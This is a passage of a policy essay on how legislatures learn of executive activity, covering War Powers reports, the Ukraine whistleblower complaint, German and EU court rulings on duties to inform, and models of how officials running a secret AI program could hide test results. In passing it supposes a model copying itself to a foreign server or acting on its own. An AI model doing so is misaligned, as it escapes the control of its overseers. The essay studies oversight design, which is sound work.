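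Congress chose to leave the largest gap, which is the amendment's exemption for nonbinding deals made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research organization, reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements in response to a lawsuit by the scholars who studied the original Act. These may have built up over many years, and many may be trivial, but the total is about twenty times the number of items in GAO's audit.

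### War Powers reports

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. Nixon had extended the Vietnam War into Cambodia without informing Congress, which learned of it four years later when an Air Force major admitted falsifying bombing reports. Under the resolution, a President who sends forces into one of the listed situations must report in writing his reasons, his legal authority, and the expected scale and duration of the involvement. If the forces have entered hostilities, he must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress authorizes the fighting.

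Bridgeman (2020), in *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, analyzed all 105 unclassified reports filed by the end of 2019 and found that every President after Nixon appeared to have largely complied with the duty to report. President Carter's only report concerned the failed attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran, which he had kept from the intelligence committees beforehand. The War Powers report also came after the raid, but the law set a deadline for it, as it had not for telling the committees. The total had passed 120 by July 2025, according to *Methodology*, the guide to the database kept by New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security. The center cannot count reports that are entirely classified.

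The number of reports is a poor guide to the amount of fighting. President Clinton filed 38, while President George W. Bush filed nine, although he invaded both Afghanistan and Iraq, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Chart Figures*. In September 2001, Congress authorized force against those responsible for that month's attacks. The executive branch holds that forces acting under such an authorization need no new 48-hour report, so a President who interprets an old authorization broadly owes fewer reports. Much of the later counterterrorism campaign therefore appeared only in summaries sent every six months.

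Everything else depends on what counts as "hostilities". The executive branch takes the word to mean an exchange of fire with the enemy, while the congressional drafters also included armed confrontations in which nobody had yet fired. Reporting hostilities starts the 60-day limit, so a President has a reason to avoid the word. Only one of the 105 reports, President Ford's on the rescue of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, cites the clause that starts the limit. Bridgeman's researchers had to infer from the text that another 37 also reported hostilities.

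Some Presidents reported on time but split the fighting across separate reports. In 1987 and 1988 American warships repeatedly clashed with Iranian forces in the Persian Gulf. President Reagan sent Congress six reports over about ten months, treating the clashes as separate incidents, each with its own 60-day limit. In the last three reports he declared the incident closed. In 2014 President Obama sent six reports on operations in Iraq in under seven weeks. In the last, sent shortly before the 60 days would have run out, he claimed authority under the 2001 law. In both cases Congress heard promptly about each event, and the dispute was over whether the events together amounted to a longer war that needed its approval.

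Officials who wanted an agreement subject to the waiting periods in atomic energy law had to report it, but the War Powers Resolution gives officials who want to continue an operation a reason to call it something less than hostilities.

Presidents did not report some other operations. The Reagan administration reported a clash with Libya in 1986 but did not report shooting down Libyan jets in 1981 and 1989. In 1984 American surveillance aircraft helped Saudi Arabia shoot down Iranian planes, and Reagan did not report it. Bridgeman thinks this arguably set a precedent for not reporting help to a partner that does the shooting. Decades later, the executive branch sent no report when it refueled Saudi aircraft for the war in Yemen.

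### Training missions that turned into fighting

The law requires the Defense Department to notify Congress at least 15 days before it begins a program to train and equip foreign forces. *Secret War* (Ebright 2022), a Brennan Center for Justice report, cites a congressional overseer who said the department listened to concerns and had sometimes waited until Congress was comfortable with a program. This is probably the best evidence that a duty to report listed events can alert Congress in time to influence a program.

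The notices, however, described training. In the Philippines, American forces could use force only in self-defense, but they set up bases in a stronghold of militant groups, patrolled nearby and predictably came under fire. Al Jazeera reported in 2011 that they had fought numerous groups, including some that were not the mission's main targets. The department often doesn't tell Congress about such fights because it considers them too minor to trigger a report. Ebright counts at least 17 countries besides Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya where the United States fought in the two decades before 2022, through its own troops, proxies or air strikes. The count covers conflicts that an average American could not name, so it includes operations that Congress knew about.

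An American team sent to Niger to train local soldiers also had a standing order that let it pursue targets away from its base. In 2017, after a failed mission to kill or capture a militant leader, fighters ambushed the team and killed four Americans and four Nigeriens. Lawmakers were startled to learn that American troops were in the country at all, though Obama had reported a deployment there in February 2013. Part of the failure lay with members who had not read the report or had forgotten it. But even careful readers could not have learned from a training notice that the trainers might also pursue militants.

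Congress responded by requiring more reports, covering operations under the 2001 law, the defense of partner forces and the orders that direct military operations. The White House and the Defense Department delayed some of these reports and failed to submit others, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Unchecked and Uncooperative*. In March 2022 the Biden administration delivered overdue reports on where and against whom American forces had fought. The reports had long classified annexes and did not go to every congressional office.

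Ruhl (2026) argues in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* that, after more than fifty years of these reports, the War Powers Resolution has failed to restrain Presidents and works mainly as a "minimal reporting framework". Its 60-day limit has rarely forced anyone to stop fighting, but its list of reportable events has worked fairly well, since Congress still hears about most openly conducted deployments within days.

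### Cyber operations, where nobody outside can check

A cyberattack can take place without troops on foreign soil or an exchange of fire. When Bridgeman published her analysis in 2020, there was no known War Powers report of a cyber operation. By then Congress had created a separate duty, now section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation.

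The duty to report "sensitive" operations depends partly on the Defense Department's own judgment. An operation generally qualifies if it targets a country or terrorist organization outside acknowledged hostilities and carries at least a medium risk on one of several measures, such as political retaliation or unwanted detection. The department assesses these risks before the operation, so an officer who rates every risk as low also decides, perhaps without thinking about Congress, that the committees need not receive a notice. Covert actions are exempt because the President reports those through findings.

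No public audit appears to show how often the department has complied with the duty to report cyber operations. Both the notices and the operations are secret, and a target may not know who attacked it, or that it was attacked. For executive agreements, a foreign government held a copy of the text, which a librarian could collect, but researchers have no comparable record of cyber operations.

### The complaint that the Director withheld

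An intelligence agency employee who sees serious wrongdoing can report an "urgent concern" to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who investigates the agencies from within the executive branch. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and then forwards it to the Director of National Intelligence. The Director has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees, with any comments. The law gives him no explicit power to stop it.

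On August 12, 2019, an employee filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, including a telephone call in which Trump had asked Ukraine's president to look into Joe Biden, a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint urgent and credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director, on August 26. Maguire consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" because the President's call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. Maguire did not forward the complaint within the seven days.

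Atkinson disagreed, and on September 9 he wrote to the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee. He told them that a complaint existed, that he had judged it urgent and credible, and that the Director had not sent it, but he did not describe what it alleged. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, demanded the complaint and subpoenaed it on September 13. The committees received it on September 25, thirty days after Atkinson had given it to Maguire.

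The duty to report failed much as it had in the Iran affair, because the official responsible had a lawyer's opinion that the event was not on the list. The main difference was that a second official who knew of the event, the inspector general, had his own channel to the committees. The law requires him to notify them if he has a dispute with the Director that the two cannot resolve.

Atkinson's letter contained almost no information, but it was enough for the committee to know what to request. A notice that a complaint exists discloses no secret, but it changes what the committee can do.

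The arrangement has weak points. An inspector general can report only what reaches him, and this complaint reached him because one employee took the risk of filing it. He also works for the executive branch. Trump announced Atkinson's removal in April 2020, saying that he no longer had full confidence in him, which might deter a future inspector general from writing a similar letter. The timing was also lucky. The complaint concerned a recent call and a continuing dispute over military aid, so the committees could still act after a month's delay.

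### What a list makes easy, and how events get around it

Unlike a standing duty, a listed-event duty gives an auditor dates to compare. GAO could show that officials concluded one agreement on November 4, 2024, and that Congress should have heard about it by the end of December but did not until the end of March.

Finding that reports were late has done little to prevent further delays. Studies have found late State Department reports ever since the Act began, usually with no consequences for the agreement or the officials. Publication is often late too. GAO found that the department missed its 120-day deadline for putting texts online about half the time. Late reports harm Congress, but the officials who cause the delay may work in an agency that has never dealt with the foreign affairs committees.

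A report can also arrive on time and give Congress little information. In 68 of the 105 War Powers reports, the President's estimate of duration was, in effect, that forces would stay until they had finished the job. Another 29 gave a specific duration, but in 24 of those the operation was already over. Bridgeman accepts that it can be difficult to predict an operation's length within two days of starting it. The next mandatory report comes after six months, long past the 60-day limit, though the resolution could have required an update one month after the first report.

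The legal citations in reports on executive agreements were often too broad to be useful. Cover memos frequently cited the whole Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, which runs to 285 pages, for agreements on subjects as different as radar data and rebuilding Honduras after a hurricane. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the precise section, if one is available. The State Department then relied on the same general statement about the President's power to represent the country abroad for every nonbinding deal whose legal basis it published through July 2026, from the Iran memorandum to a political understanding on the military use of artificial intelligence. GAO found that the department did not collect the legal authorities for these deals from the agencies that made them, although the law requires the department to report those authorities.

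Officials can also shape an event so that it falls outside the list. In the 1980s the United States kept its military advisers in Central America away from places where fighting was likely and did not equip them for combat, so arguably none of the War Powers triggers applied. This may have been sensible policy, and it also kept American soldiers safer. But a President who can do the same thing in a reportable or an unreportable way will sometimes choose the unreportable one, and Congress can't easily tell whether he did so for safety or to avoid reporting.

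An event that is on no list can go unreported even if officials make no effort to hide it. Congress added cyber operations to its reporting lists 44 years after the War Powers Resolution, and nonbinding deals 50 years after the Case-Zablocki Act. It usually extended the lists only after an investigation, a whistleblower, an ambush or a lawsuit exposed what they had missed.

The exemptions tend to protect the most secret work. The War Powers Resolution applies to the armed forces, and the executive branch has long maintained that it doesn't cover covert operations, even when the CIA directs thousands of fighters. The amended Case-Zablocki Act exempts nonbinding deals made under military and intelligence authorities. Congress does learn of some of this work through the intelligence committees, but for a nonbinding deal with a foreign intelligence service, the only remaining duty may be the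 general one to keep those committees fully and currently informed.

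## What happens when a court can rule on what "fully informed" means?

American courts have rarely said what "fully and currently informed" requires, so Congress and the executive branch have argued over loose qualifiers such as "due regard" and "timely". European legislatures have gone to court over similar wording and won.

Article 23 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires the government to inform the Bundestag, the elected parliament, about European Union matters "comprehensively and at the earliest possible date". Under Article 218(10) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Parliament must be "immediately and fully informed" while the EU negotiates an agreement with another country. Both are standing duties, though the EU duty lasts only as long as the negotiation.

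### Drafts that came by way of Austria

In 2010 and 2011 the euro countries negotiated a treaty to create the European Stability Mechanism, a permanent fund for lending to members in financial trouble. Germany would have to guarantee part of the money, so the treaty affected the Bundestag's control of the budget. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) reconstructed what the government had told the Bundestag and when.

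Members knew about the negotiations from the press and began asking for the papers in January 2011. The finance ministry gave several reasons for not sending them. It said a plan quoted in a newspaper was a compilation of internal working papers, and argued that the fund was a project of the euro countries, not the EU, and that the committees were entitled only to oral reports on meetings of the euro countries' finance ministers. In March an official gave one committee an English summary of the fund's terms, which he said had "advantages over a German translation".

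A draft of the treaty dated April 6 reached the Bundestag through informal channels. Members also had to ask for drafts from Austria, whose government had already given them to its own parliament. The German finance ministry sent a draft on May 17, almost six weeks after the date on the leaked one.

Meanwhile the Chancellor and the French President were promoting a separate agreement on economic policy, which became the Euro Plus Pact. They presented the idea to other European leaders at lunch on February 4, 2011. The magazine *Der Spiegel* had described the plan four days earlier, and a news website offered a draft for download. When the Bundestag asked for the papers, the economics ministry replied that the government was still consulting internally. The Chancellery emailed a draft on the morning of March 11, and the leaders agreed on the pact that day.

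The Green parliamentary group, then in opposition, sued the government. In June 2012 the court ruled unanimously that the government had violated the Bundestag's right to information on both the fund and the pact.

### What the judges read into the words

The government first argued that neither agreement was a "European Union matter", since the countries were acting outside EU law. The court disagreed, holding that an international agreement counts if it supplements EU law or is especially close to it, and that judges must look at the agreement's content, aims and effects as a whole. An official therefore cannot avoid the duty by choosing a different legal form, as US officials could when they made a nonbinding deal instead of an executive agreement.

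The court then explained what "comprehensively" covers. The government must report its own initiatives and positions and pass on papers from EU bodies and other member states. The duty extends to unofficial papers, and it can extend to discussions that nobody wrote down. It applies regardless of how the government obtained the information. The government must give the Bundestag more detail as a matter becomes more complex, intrudes further on parliament's powers or comes closer to a formal decision. For a minor matter, or one at a very early stage, it may send only the main points, provided that members learn enough to ask for more. The court also did not want the government to flood the Bundestag with paper. Deciding how much to send still takes judgment, but the government's judgment is no longer final.

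On timing, the judges looked at how parliament chose the words in 1992. Its drafters had rejected "in good time" because it would have left the date to the government's discretion. The court concluded that the Bundestag must have the information early enough to study the matter and prepare an opinion before the government makes any declaration to the outside world, especially a binding one. The government must forward documents as soon as it has them, and may delay only to check whether Article 23 applies. Charles Cooper's reading of "in a timely fashion", by contrast, let the President decide when disclosure was safe.

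The Chancellor had told a committee that information in a fast-moving crisis had only a "finite half-life". The court accepted that drafts change, but said the government must then send updates. If the government waited for a finished text, the Bundestag could only accept or reject it, which Article 23 was meant to prevent.

The government must normally inform the Bundestag as a whole, in writing. Oral briefings may supplement the documents but can replace them only in narrow circumstances, for example when no document exists and nobody can produce one in time. The day before the February lunch, a minister of state had telephoned the party spokespersons on the EU affairs committee. The court held that they were the wrong recipients and that he had told them almost nothing. Briefing a few leaders would therefore fail the German test unless the Bundestag itself had chosen that arrangement.

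The judges also rejected confidentiality as a reason to withhold information. If a document needs protection, the government must mark it confidential and send it under the Bundestag's security rules.

They gave a reason for reading the duty so broadly. In 1992 members of the Bundestag wanted their opinions on EU matters to bind the government. The government resisted, so the members settled for a weaker duty to take their opinions into account, but insisted in return on a stricter duty to inform them. The US intelligence committees also lack a veto over what they hear about, so the same argument would support a strict reading of "fully" in American law. No American court is known to have adopted it.

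### The limit for undecided deliberation

The court set one firm limit. The government may deliberate confidentially within a core area of responsibility, which includes discussions in the cabinet and within and between ministries. The Bundestag has no right to be told about these deliberations until the government has finished forming its own opinion.

An official could stretch this limit by calling every awkward matter undecided. The German government tried something close to that when it argued that it had no agreed position on the economic pact before February 4. The court answered that the protection ends once the government's thinking is concrete enough to publish interim results, or once the government intends to consult others on the basis of its own position. On February 2, a government spokesman had told reporters that the leaders would discuss economic coordination at the summit.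 The government might still have been arguing about the pact's contents, but it had decided to propose one, and it owed the Bundestag at least an outline before the summit.

### What the ruling changed

The court ruled that the government had broken the law more than a year after the government withheld the papers. According to The Irish Times' *German court rules Merkel did not inform MPs on ESM*, the ruling had no immediate effect on the rescue fund, and the Bundestag was due to vote on ratification the following week.

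Its effect on later practice was larger. Schröder (2013) explains in *Das novellierte Gesetz über die Zusammenarbeit von Bundesregierung und Deutschem Bundestag* that the ruling required changes to the statute that details the government's duties. The new version took effect in July 2013.

Two years later, in July 2015, the government was late again. The euro countries were negotiating over whether Greece should keep the euro or leave it for a time. Almost six years afterwards, the court found that the government had told the Bundestag of its negotiating line too late (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2021). A constitutional clause, a leading judgment and a rewritten statute had not ensured prompt notice in a crisis, although nobody knows how much worse the government's reporting would have been without them.

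### Pirates, Mauritius and Tanzania

The European Parliament had even less power over the agreement that produced the leading EU ruling. An EU naval force was arresting suspected pirates off Somalia, and the EU wanted Mauritius to put some of them on trial. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, authorised negotiations on March 22, 2010 and wrote to the Parliament the same day. It approved the agreement on July 12, 2011, and the EU and Mauritius signed it two days later. The Council did not tell the Parliament until October 17, more than three months after approving the agreement and 17 days after publishing the decision in the EU's *Official Journal*.

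In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2014), the Parliament sued on two grounds. It argued that the agreement needed its consent, and lost on that ground because the agreement belonged to foreign and security policy, where the treaties give the Parliament a limited role. It also argued that the Council had not kept it informed.

As Peers (2014) explains in a commentary on the case, the court first had to decide whether it could hear this complaint, since the treaties largely exclude foreign and security policy from its jurisdiction. The judges read the exclusion narrowly. They reasoned that the duty to inform is part of the general procedure for making international agreements, so they could enforce it even when they could not review the agreement itself.

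The Council argued that the delay was only slightly longer than usual and included the summer break, and that the Parliament could have read the decision in the *Official Journal*. The court answered that a decision must be published to take effect, but that the Parliament needs information for a different purpose, which is to scrutinise the EU's actions abroad and check that the Council has not bypassed the Parliament's powers.

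The court treated the duty as an "essential procedural requirement", so breaching it invalidated the Council's decision. But the judges kept the decision's effects in force, as both sides had asked, because otherwise the trials of suspected pirates might have been harmed. The agreement with Mauritius continued to operate. The case took two and a half years.

The Council made a similar agreement with Tanzania in 2014. According to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime law rulings, the Parliament again argued that the agreement needed its consent and that the Council had not kept it informed at every stage. On June 14, 2016, the court again rejected the first argument and accepted the second. It annulled the Council's decision but preserved its effects. The Council had approved the Tanzania agreement before the Mauritius ruling, so the second case does not show that the Council ignored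 that ruling.

Under these rulings, a court can annul a decision because the legislature was not told, a sanction that American law lacks. So far the sanction has been mild. A government that expects judges to preserve its agreement loses little by reporting late, apart from the embarrassment and having to adopt the decision again.

### Search terms for the NSA

Germany's intelligence services are a closer comparison than the rescue fund or the pirate agreements, neither of which was a secret program. Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz über die parlamentarische Kontrolle nachrichtendienstlicher Tätigkeit des Bundes* (2009), a small panel of members oversees the domestic intelligence service, the military counterintelligence service and the foreign intelligence service (BND). The panel deliberates in secret and must meet at least once a quarter.

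The law sets a hybrid duty. As the text stood in January 2017, the government had to inform the panel "comprehensively" about the services' general activities and about events of special importance. It gave three examples of such events:

- significant changes in the country's internal or external security
- events inside a service that considerably affect its work
- individual incidents that have become the subject of political debate or press coverage

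The 2015 wording may have been different. The third example is a weak trigger for a secret program because it takes effect only after the public has heard about the incident.

In April 2015 the German press reported that the BND had been running search terms supplied by the NSA, such as telephone numbers and email addresses, through its own surveillance systems. Some of the terms targeted European governments and companies. The panel appears to have learned of the problem at about the same time as the public. If so, neither part of the duty had revealed it. The government could describe its cooperation with the NSA as a general activity without mentioning any particular target, and it could report the improper targets as a special event only if someone recognised them and passed the information up.

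The panel also investigated the search terms that the BND had chosen for itself. According to a later Bundestag paper, the investigation found considerable structural and technical defects and legally questionable justifications for using sensitive terms, and the panel had been informed of these problems late and insufficiently. The panel published its criticism in July 2016 as the Bundestag's *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2016). The government could not blame an ally's secrecy in this case because the search terms were the BND's own.

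The panel had powers beyond receiving reports. The 2017 text lets it demand files, enter the services' offices at any time and question their staff, and employees may write to it directly about problems at work. But before 2015 its members would have had to think to ask what the NSA's search terms contained.

The law also excuses the government from handing over information that the German services do not control, but the government must then inform the panel and, if asked, take suitable steps to obtain permission to share it. The government may also refuse information for compelling reasons related to access to intelligence, to protect other people's privacy, or because the matter falls within the government's confidential core. The responsible minister must explain any refusal to the panel.

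### Who can go to court over a secret

If the government withholds information, the panel can sue it in the Constitutional Court only if at least two-thirds of the panel's members agree. A majority of the Bundestag elects those members, so the governing parties can expect to hold enough seats to block a lawsuit. The Greens did not need such support when they sued over the euro. The panel also has an easier remedy, because it must report to the Bundestag at least twice in each parliamentary term and say whether the government has met its duty to inform.

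The dispute over the NSA's search terms did reach the Constitutional Court, through a separate parliamentary committee of inquiry that had asked for the list. In 2016 the court allowed the government to withhold it, because the United States had not consented and disclosure could have damaged intelligence cooperation. Four years earlier the same court had refused to accept confidentiality as an excuse, but in this case the secret belonged partly to another country.

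The judges have left parliament some access to secret matters. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2014) held that if members of the Bundestag ask about a particular export of weapons of war, the government must say whether the Federal Security Council, a cabinet committee, has approved it. The government does not have to give further details or discuss pending cases. Members are therefore guaranteed a minimum of information, but only after the decision and only if they ask.

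### What a classified program could borrow

A legislature could copy much of the 2012 standard into a statute for a classified program. The statute could require officials to give the whole committee copies of existing documents before they commit the program to anything, and to mark the documents secret instead of withholding them. These rules would not require the documents to become public, and they would replace several vague words in American law with requirements that a committee could check.

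The limit on the duty to inform during undecided deliberation is harder to apply to a secret AI program. In the euro case, that limit ended when the government prepared to approach other countries. A secret program may never have to consult anyone outside, so a Director could describe a training run as under discussion until the day it began. The statute would have to name a different point at which deliberation ends, such as the day the program reserves the computers.

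The duty would also have to cover an activity regardless of who carries it out or what legal form it takes. Some members of the Bundestag have complained in a question, published in a Bundestag paper, that the control panel does not oversee the armed forces' own intelligence branch. The law names three services, and that branch is not one of them. The 2012 ruling avoided a similar gap by looking at what an agreement did rather than its legal form. But the court expressly left open whether its standard applies to the EU's foreign and security policy.

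Annulment, like the waiting periods in US atomic energy law, applies only to legal acts, and starting a training run is not one. A ruling two years later might improve the next report, but the model would already exist.

The largest difference is what the legislature already knows. The Bundestag could describe the papers it wanted because newspapers had quoted them and its own office in Brussels had reported that one of them existed. The European Parliament knew that negotiations with Mauritius had begun because the Council had told it. Both could therefore prove what they had not received. A committee that has never heard of a training run has no case to bring, however strictly the court would read "fully informed".

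## Why does each design miss what it misses?

Lists of reportable events have tended to miss activities that nobody thought to include, such as cyber operations, and activities that officials reshaped to stay off the list. Standing duties to keep a legislature informed have tended to miss matters that officials knew about but considered too sensitive, too minor or already mentioned. Legal scholars, political scientists and economists have all studied parts of this problem, but few of them considered secret programs.

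### Deciding in advance or afterwards

Legal scholars call a command a rule if the lawmaker settles its details in advance, and a standard if someone settles them later. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret, both for the people deciding how to act and for the court that later judges them. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives the example of water pollution. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would ban the release of hazardous substances and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

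A listed-event duty is like the list of substances, because the legislature's staff must work out which events matter before writing it. A standing duty is like the general ban, because officials need time and legal advice each time they decide whether an awkward result is worth reporting.

Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be better for frequent activities, and standards for behavior so varied that any particular case is rare. Many small shops dispose of dry-cleaning fluid, so it makes sense to work out a safe method once and tell them all. Rules for a rarely used substance may not be worth writing, because most of the situations they would cover will never arise.

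Suppose, with invented numbers, that drafting a trigger takes 200 hours of staff work and saves 10 hours of argument each time the event occurs. The time saved equals the drafting time after 20 events. A trigger for new training runs would reach that point in 20 months if the program started one every month, but a trigger for a model copying itself to a foreign server might never be used.

Frequency matters less when a single event could be disastrous. A committee would accept 200 hours of work on a trigger that caught one such event in thirty years. But a trigger works only if the list's drafters can describe the event beforehand. Suppose officials would report 90 percent of the events on a list but only 60 percent of significant events under a standing duty. The list would catch more only if its drafters had foreseen more than two-thirds of the significant events. That much foresight was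 plausible for the contracts and agreements in atomic energy law, which were familiar kinds of document. It is much less plausible for a technology whose builders are still discovering what it does, which is the main reason a standing duty suits new technology better.

Kaplow's work also contains an objection to that argument. Lawmakers often revise rules in heavily regulated fields such as tax and pollution, and he doubted that rules there change more slowly than courts change their application of a general standard such as negligence. A legislature could likewise update its reporting triggers every year, but for a secret program it would need something like a standing duty to keep it informed in order to learn which events belong on the list.

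A standing duty covers everything, but an official with an hour to prepare a briefing will consider only a few obvious matters. Kaplow made a similar point about standards, which people assume allow for every relevant factor. That would be true only if the person applying the standard had almost unlimited time. A carefully drafted list may lead the official to report things they would overlook under a duty to keep the legislature "fully informed".

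Kaplow's analysis also assumes that an adjudicator eventually decides what the standard requires, and that people act on what they expect the adjudicator to decide. German judges did this for the Bundestag, but American courts have not done it for the intelligence committees, so the agencies largely decide for themselves what "fully" requires. Unsurprisingly, their rules for written notice came to center on "significant" activities. The committees did obtain something like a precedent, which in Kaplow's terms converts a standard into a rule, when the mining of Nicaragua's harbors led Casey to sign a more specific agreement. Kaplow asked why legal systems wait for a case when they could study the question and announce a rule earlier. A committee overseeing a secret program often has to wait because it doesn't know which question to study until something goes wrong.

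Detailed rules written in advance help people who want to evade the law. Kaplow noted that tax authorities may benefit from some uncertainty because it makes their rules harder to get around. A Director can plan a training run just below a reporting threshold, but a duty to keep the committee "fully" informed sets no such threshold. More precise self-reporting rules can also lead people to gather information solely to work out how best to report what they have done.

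### Alarms that nobody outside can set off

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished between police patrols and fire alarms as ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In a police patrol, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work themselves, looking for violations. With a fire alarm, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups see what the agency is doing, complain about it and perhaps sue, and Congress responds to the complaints.

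Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. When they patrol, they spend much of their time examining activities that nobody objects to, and they still miss violations outside their sample. Alarms direct them to problems that voters care about, and the people who complain bear much of the burden of finding those problems. A Congress that seems to neglect oversight may therefore have sensibly left the monitoring to others.

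Oversight that relies on complaints from outsiders works only if they can see enough to complain, and secrecy leaves few who can. Those few will mainly notice what harms them. A training run that produces a dangerous model harms nobody until someone uses the model or the model acts on its own, so the committee may receive no complaint while it can still stop the run.

A secret program lacks the outsiders who would otherwise alert Congress, so both duties rely on the program to report on itself. A listed-event duty requires it to set off an alarm about its own conduct. A standing duty is closer to a patrol, but the program chooses the route. In the cases McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind, the person who sounds the alarm wants Congress to hear it, but a Director often does not. An inspector general with a separate channel to the committee, such as the one who revealed the existence of the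 Ukraine complaint, can partly substitute for an outsider.

*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes one group of scholars who assume that bureaucrats will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and another who assume that oversight is enough to deal with the problem. The paper instead examines the conditions under which legislators can learn from what others tell them. The two that matter most here are that the informant wants what the legislators want, or would lose something by misleading them. The Atomic Energy Commission largely met the first condition in its dealings with the Joint Committee, since both usually wanted the program to grow. A committee that wants to restrain a program cannot count on shared aims, so it needs the program's officials to have something to lose by misleading it.

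The committee could also have its own staff inspect the program. If the program records 400 test sessions a year and the staff examine 20 at random, they have a 5 percent chance of picking the single session that produced an alarming result. If the same problem appeared in ten sessions, the chance of finding at least one would be about 40 percent. Random inspection is therefore much better at finding repeated practices than single events. It also requires a complete record, and a program could hide a test by leaving it out. Members of Congress also get little political reward for inspecting a program that they are not allowed to discuss with voters.

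### When silence should count as bad news

A committee cannot inspect everything, so it has to draw conclusions from what the program does not report. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why an informed party's silence should usually count against it.

Suppose the Director has a model's safety test score, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The Director wants the committee to think the score is high. The law allows the Director to withhold the score but not to report a false one, and the committee knows that a score exists.

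If the committee took silence to mean an average score of 50, any Director with a score above 50 would disclose it. Only Directors with scores of 50 or below would then stay silent, so the committee should lower its estimate to 25. Directors with scores above 25 would now have a reason to disclose, which lowers the estimate to 12.5, and the process continues until only a Director with a score of zero has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unraveling. In theory, a committee that assumed the worst about silence would learn every score without any duty to report.

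Unraveling requires the committee to know that the Director has the information, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. If the test may never have taken place, silence could mean that there is no score. The committee can no longer assume the worst, because that would be unfair to a Director who has run no test and cannot prove it. A Director with a poor score can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no score.

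The size of this hiding place depends on how likely the test was. If *q* is the probability that a score exists, the Director does best to hide every score below

100 × √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

The Director hides scores below a cutoff, the score at which the committee would form the same opinion whether the Director spoke or stayed silent. The cutoff falls as the committee becomes surer that the program ran the test, but even a small doubt lets the Director hide some bad results. It is about 41 if the committee thinks there is an even chance that the test took place, 24 if it is 90 percent sure, and 9 if it is 99 percent sure.

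A legislature could reduce this doubt by requiring the program to announce its tests in advance. A committee with a schedule of tests could see which results were missing and demand them. This would help with much of a secret program's planned work, but not with accidents, which can't be scheduled.

The theory also assumes that the committee knows which results the Director would prefer to hide. A company's managers usually want investors to expect higher profits. But the Director of an AI program might hide a failure for fear of losing funding, or an unexpected leap in the model's abilities for fear that the committee would impose restrictions. A skeptical committee could not assume that a hidden result was the lowest possible score, because it might be at the top of the scale.

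### What a quiet quarter tells the committee

The committee's inference is simpler for an event than for a score, because an event either happens or does not. Let *p* be the probability, before the committee considers what it has heard, that an important event occurred during some period. Let *h* be the probability that the committee hears nothing if such an event occurs, either because the program concealed it or because nobody recognised it.

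The committee hears nothing in two situations. Either there was an event and the news did not arrive, which has probability *ph*, or there was no event, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that an event occurred, given the silence, is therefore

*ph* / (*ph* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose the chance of an event in any quarter is 30 percent. If half of all events stay hidden, the chance that a quarter with no report had an event is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18 percent. If only one in ten stays hidden, it is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70), or about 4 percent. The last column of the table assumes that the quarters are independent.

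| Chance that an event stays hidden (*h*) | Chance that one occurred in a silent quarter | Chance of at least one in four silent quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 76% |
| 50% | 18% | 54% |
| 10% | 4% | 15% |

When every event stays hidden, the committee learns nothing from silence and its estimate stays at 30 percent. When half stay hidden, one quiet quarter is mildly reassuring, but after a quiet year the committee should think it slightly more likely than not that it has missed something. A committee that grows more relaxed with each quiet quarter is mistaken unless it has separate evidence that *h* is low.

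Although no committee can look up *p* or *h*, the formula shows what a reporting duty has to achieve. A legislature cannot do much about how often important events occur in a program it knows little about, but it can try to lower the chance that they stay hidden.

### What a signature adds

A nothing-to-report certificate makes silence informative, because a Director who wants to hide a break-in must either sign a false document or fail to file one. The committee would notice a missing certificate at once and, by Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, could treat it as bad news because it knows the Director was able to sign.

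Signing the certificate also carries legal risk. The general federal law against false statements covers documents that a statute requires an official to submit to Congress, so knowingly signing a false certificate might be a crime. But the Justice Department, which belongs to the same executive branch as the program, would decide whether to prosecute.

If fear of signing a false certificate reduced *h* from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of a hidden event in a quiet quarter would fall from 18 to 4 percent. A signature alone probably wouldn't reduce *h* that much, because deliberate withholding by officials is only one reason events stay hidden.

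Suppose a list covers 80 percent of important events, the program's staff recognise 80 percent of the covered events as reportable, and the Director passes on 80 percent of those. The committee then hears about roughly 51 percent of important events. If having to sign a certificate led the Director to pass on everything the staff recognised, the committee would hear about 64 percent, and the chance of a hidden event in a quiet quarter would fall only from about 17 to 13 percent. If the Director also searched the records properly before signing, so that recognition rose to 95 percent, the chance would fall to about 9 percent. Getting it down to 4 percent would also require a list that covered about 95 percent of important events.

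A certificate can also make recognition worse, because the signer is safer not knowing about awkward events. Some of the CIA officers who briefed Congress during the Iran-Contra affair likewise tried not to learn about North's network. Congress dealt with a similar problem in company law through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' regular reports. They must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. A Director who had to certify that staff had searched the system logs and asked every team leader would find it harder to rely on ignorance.

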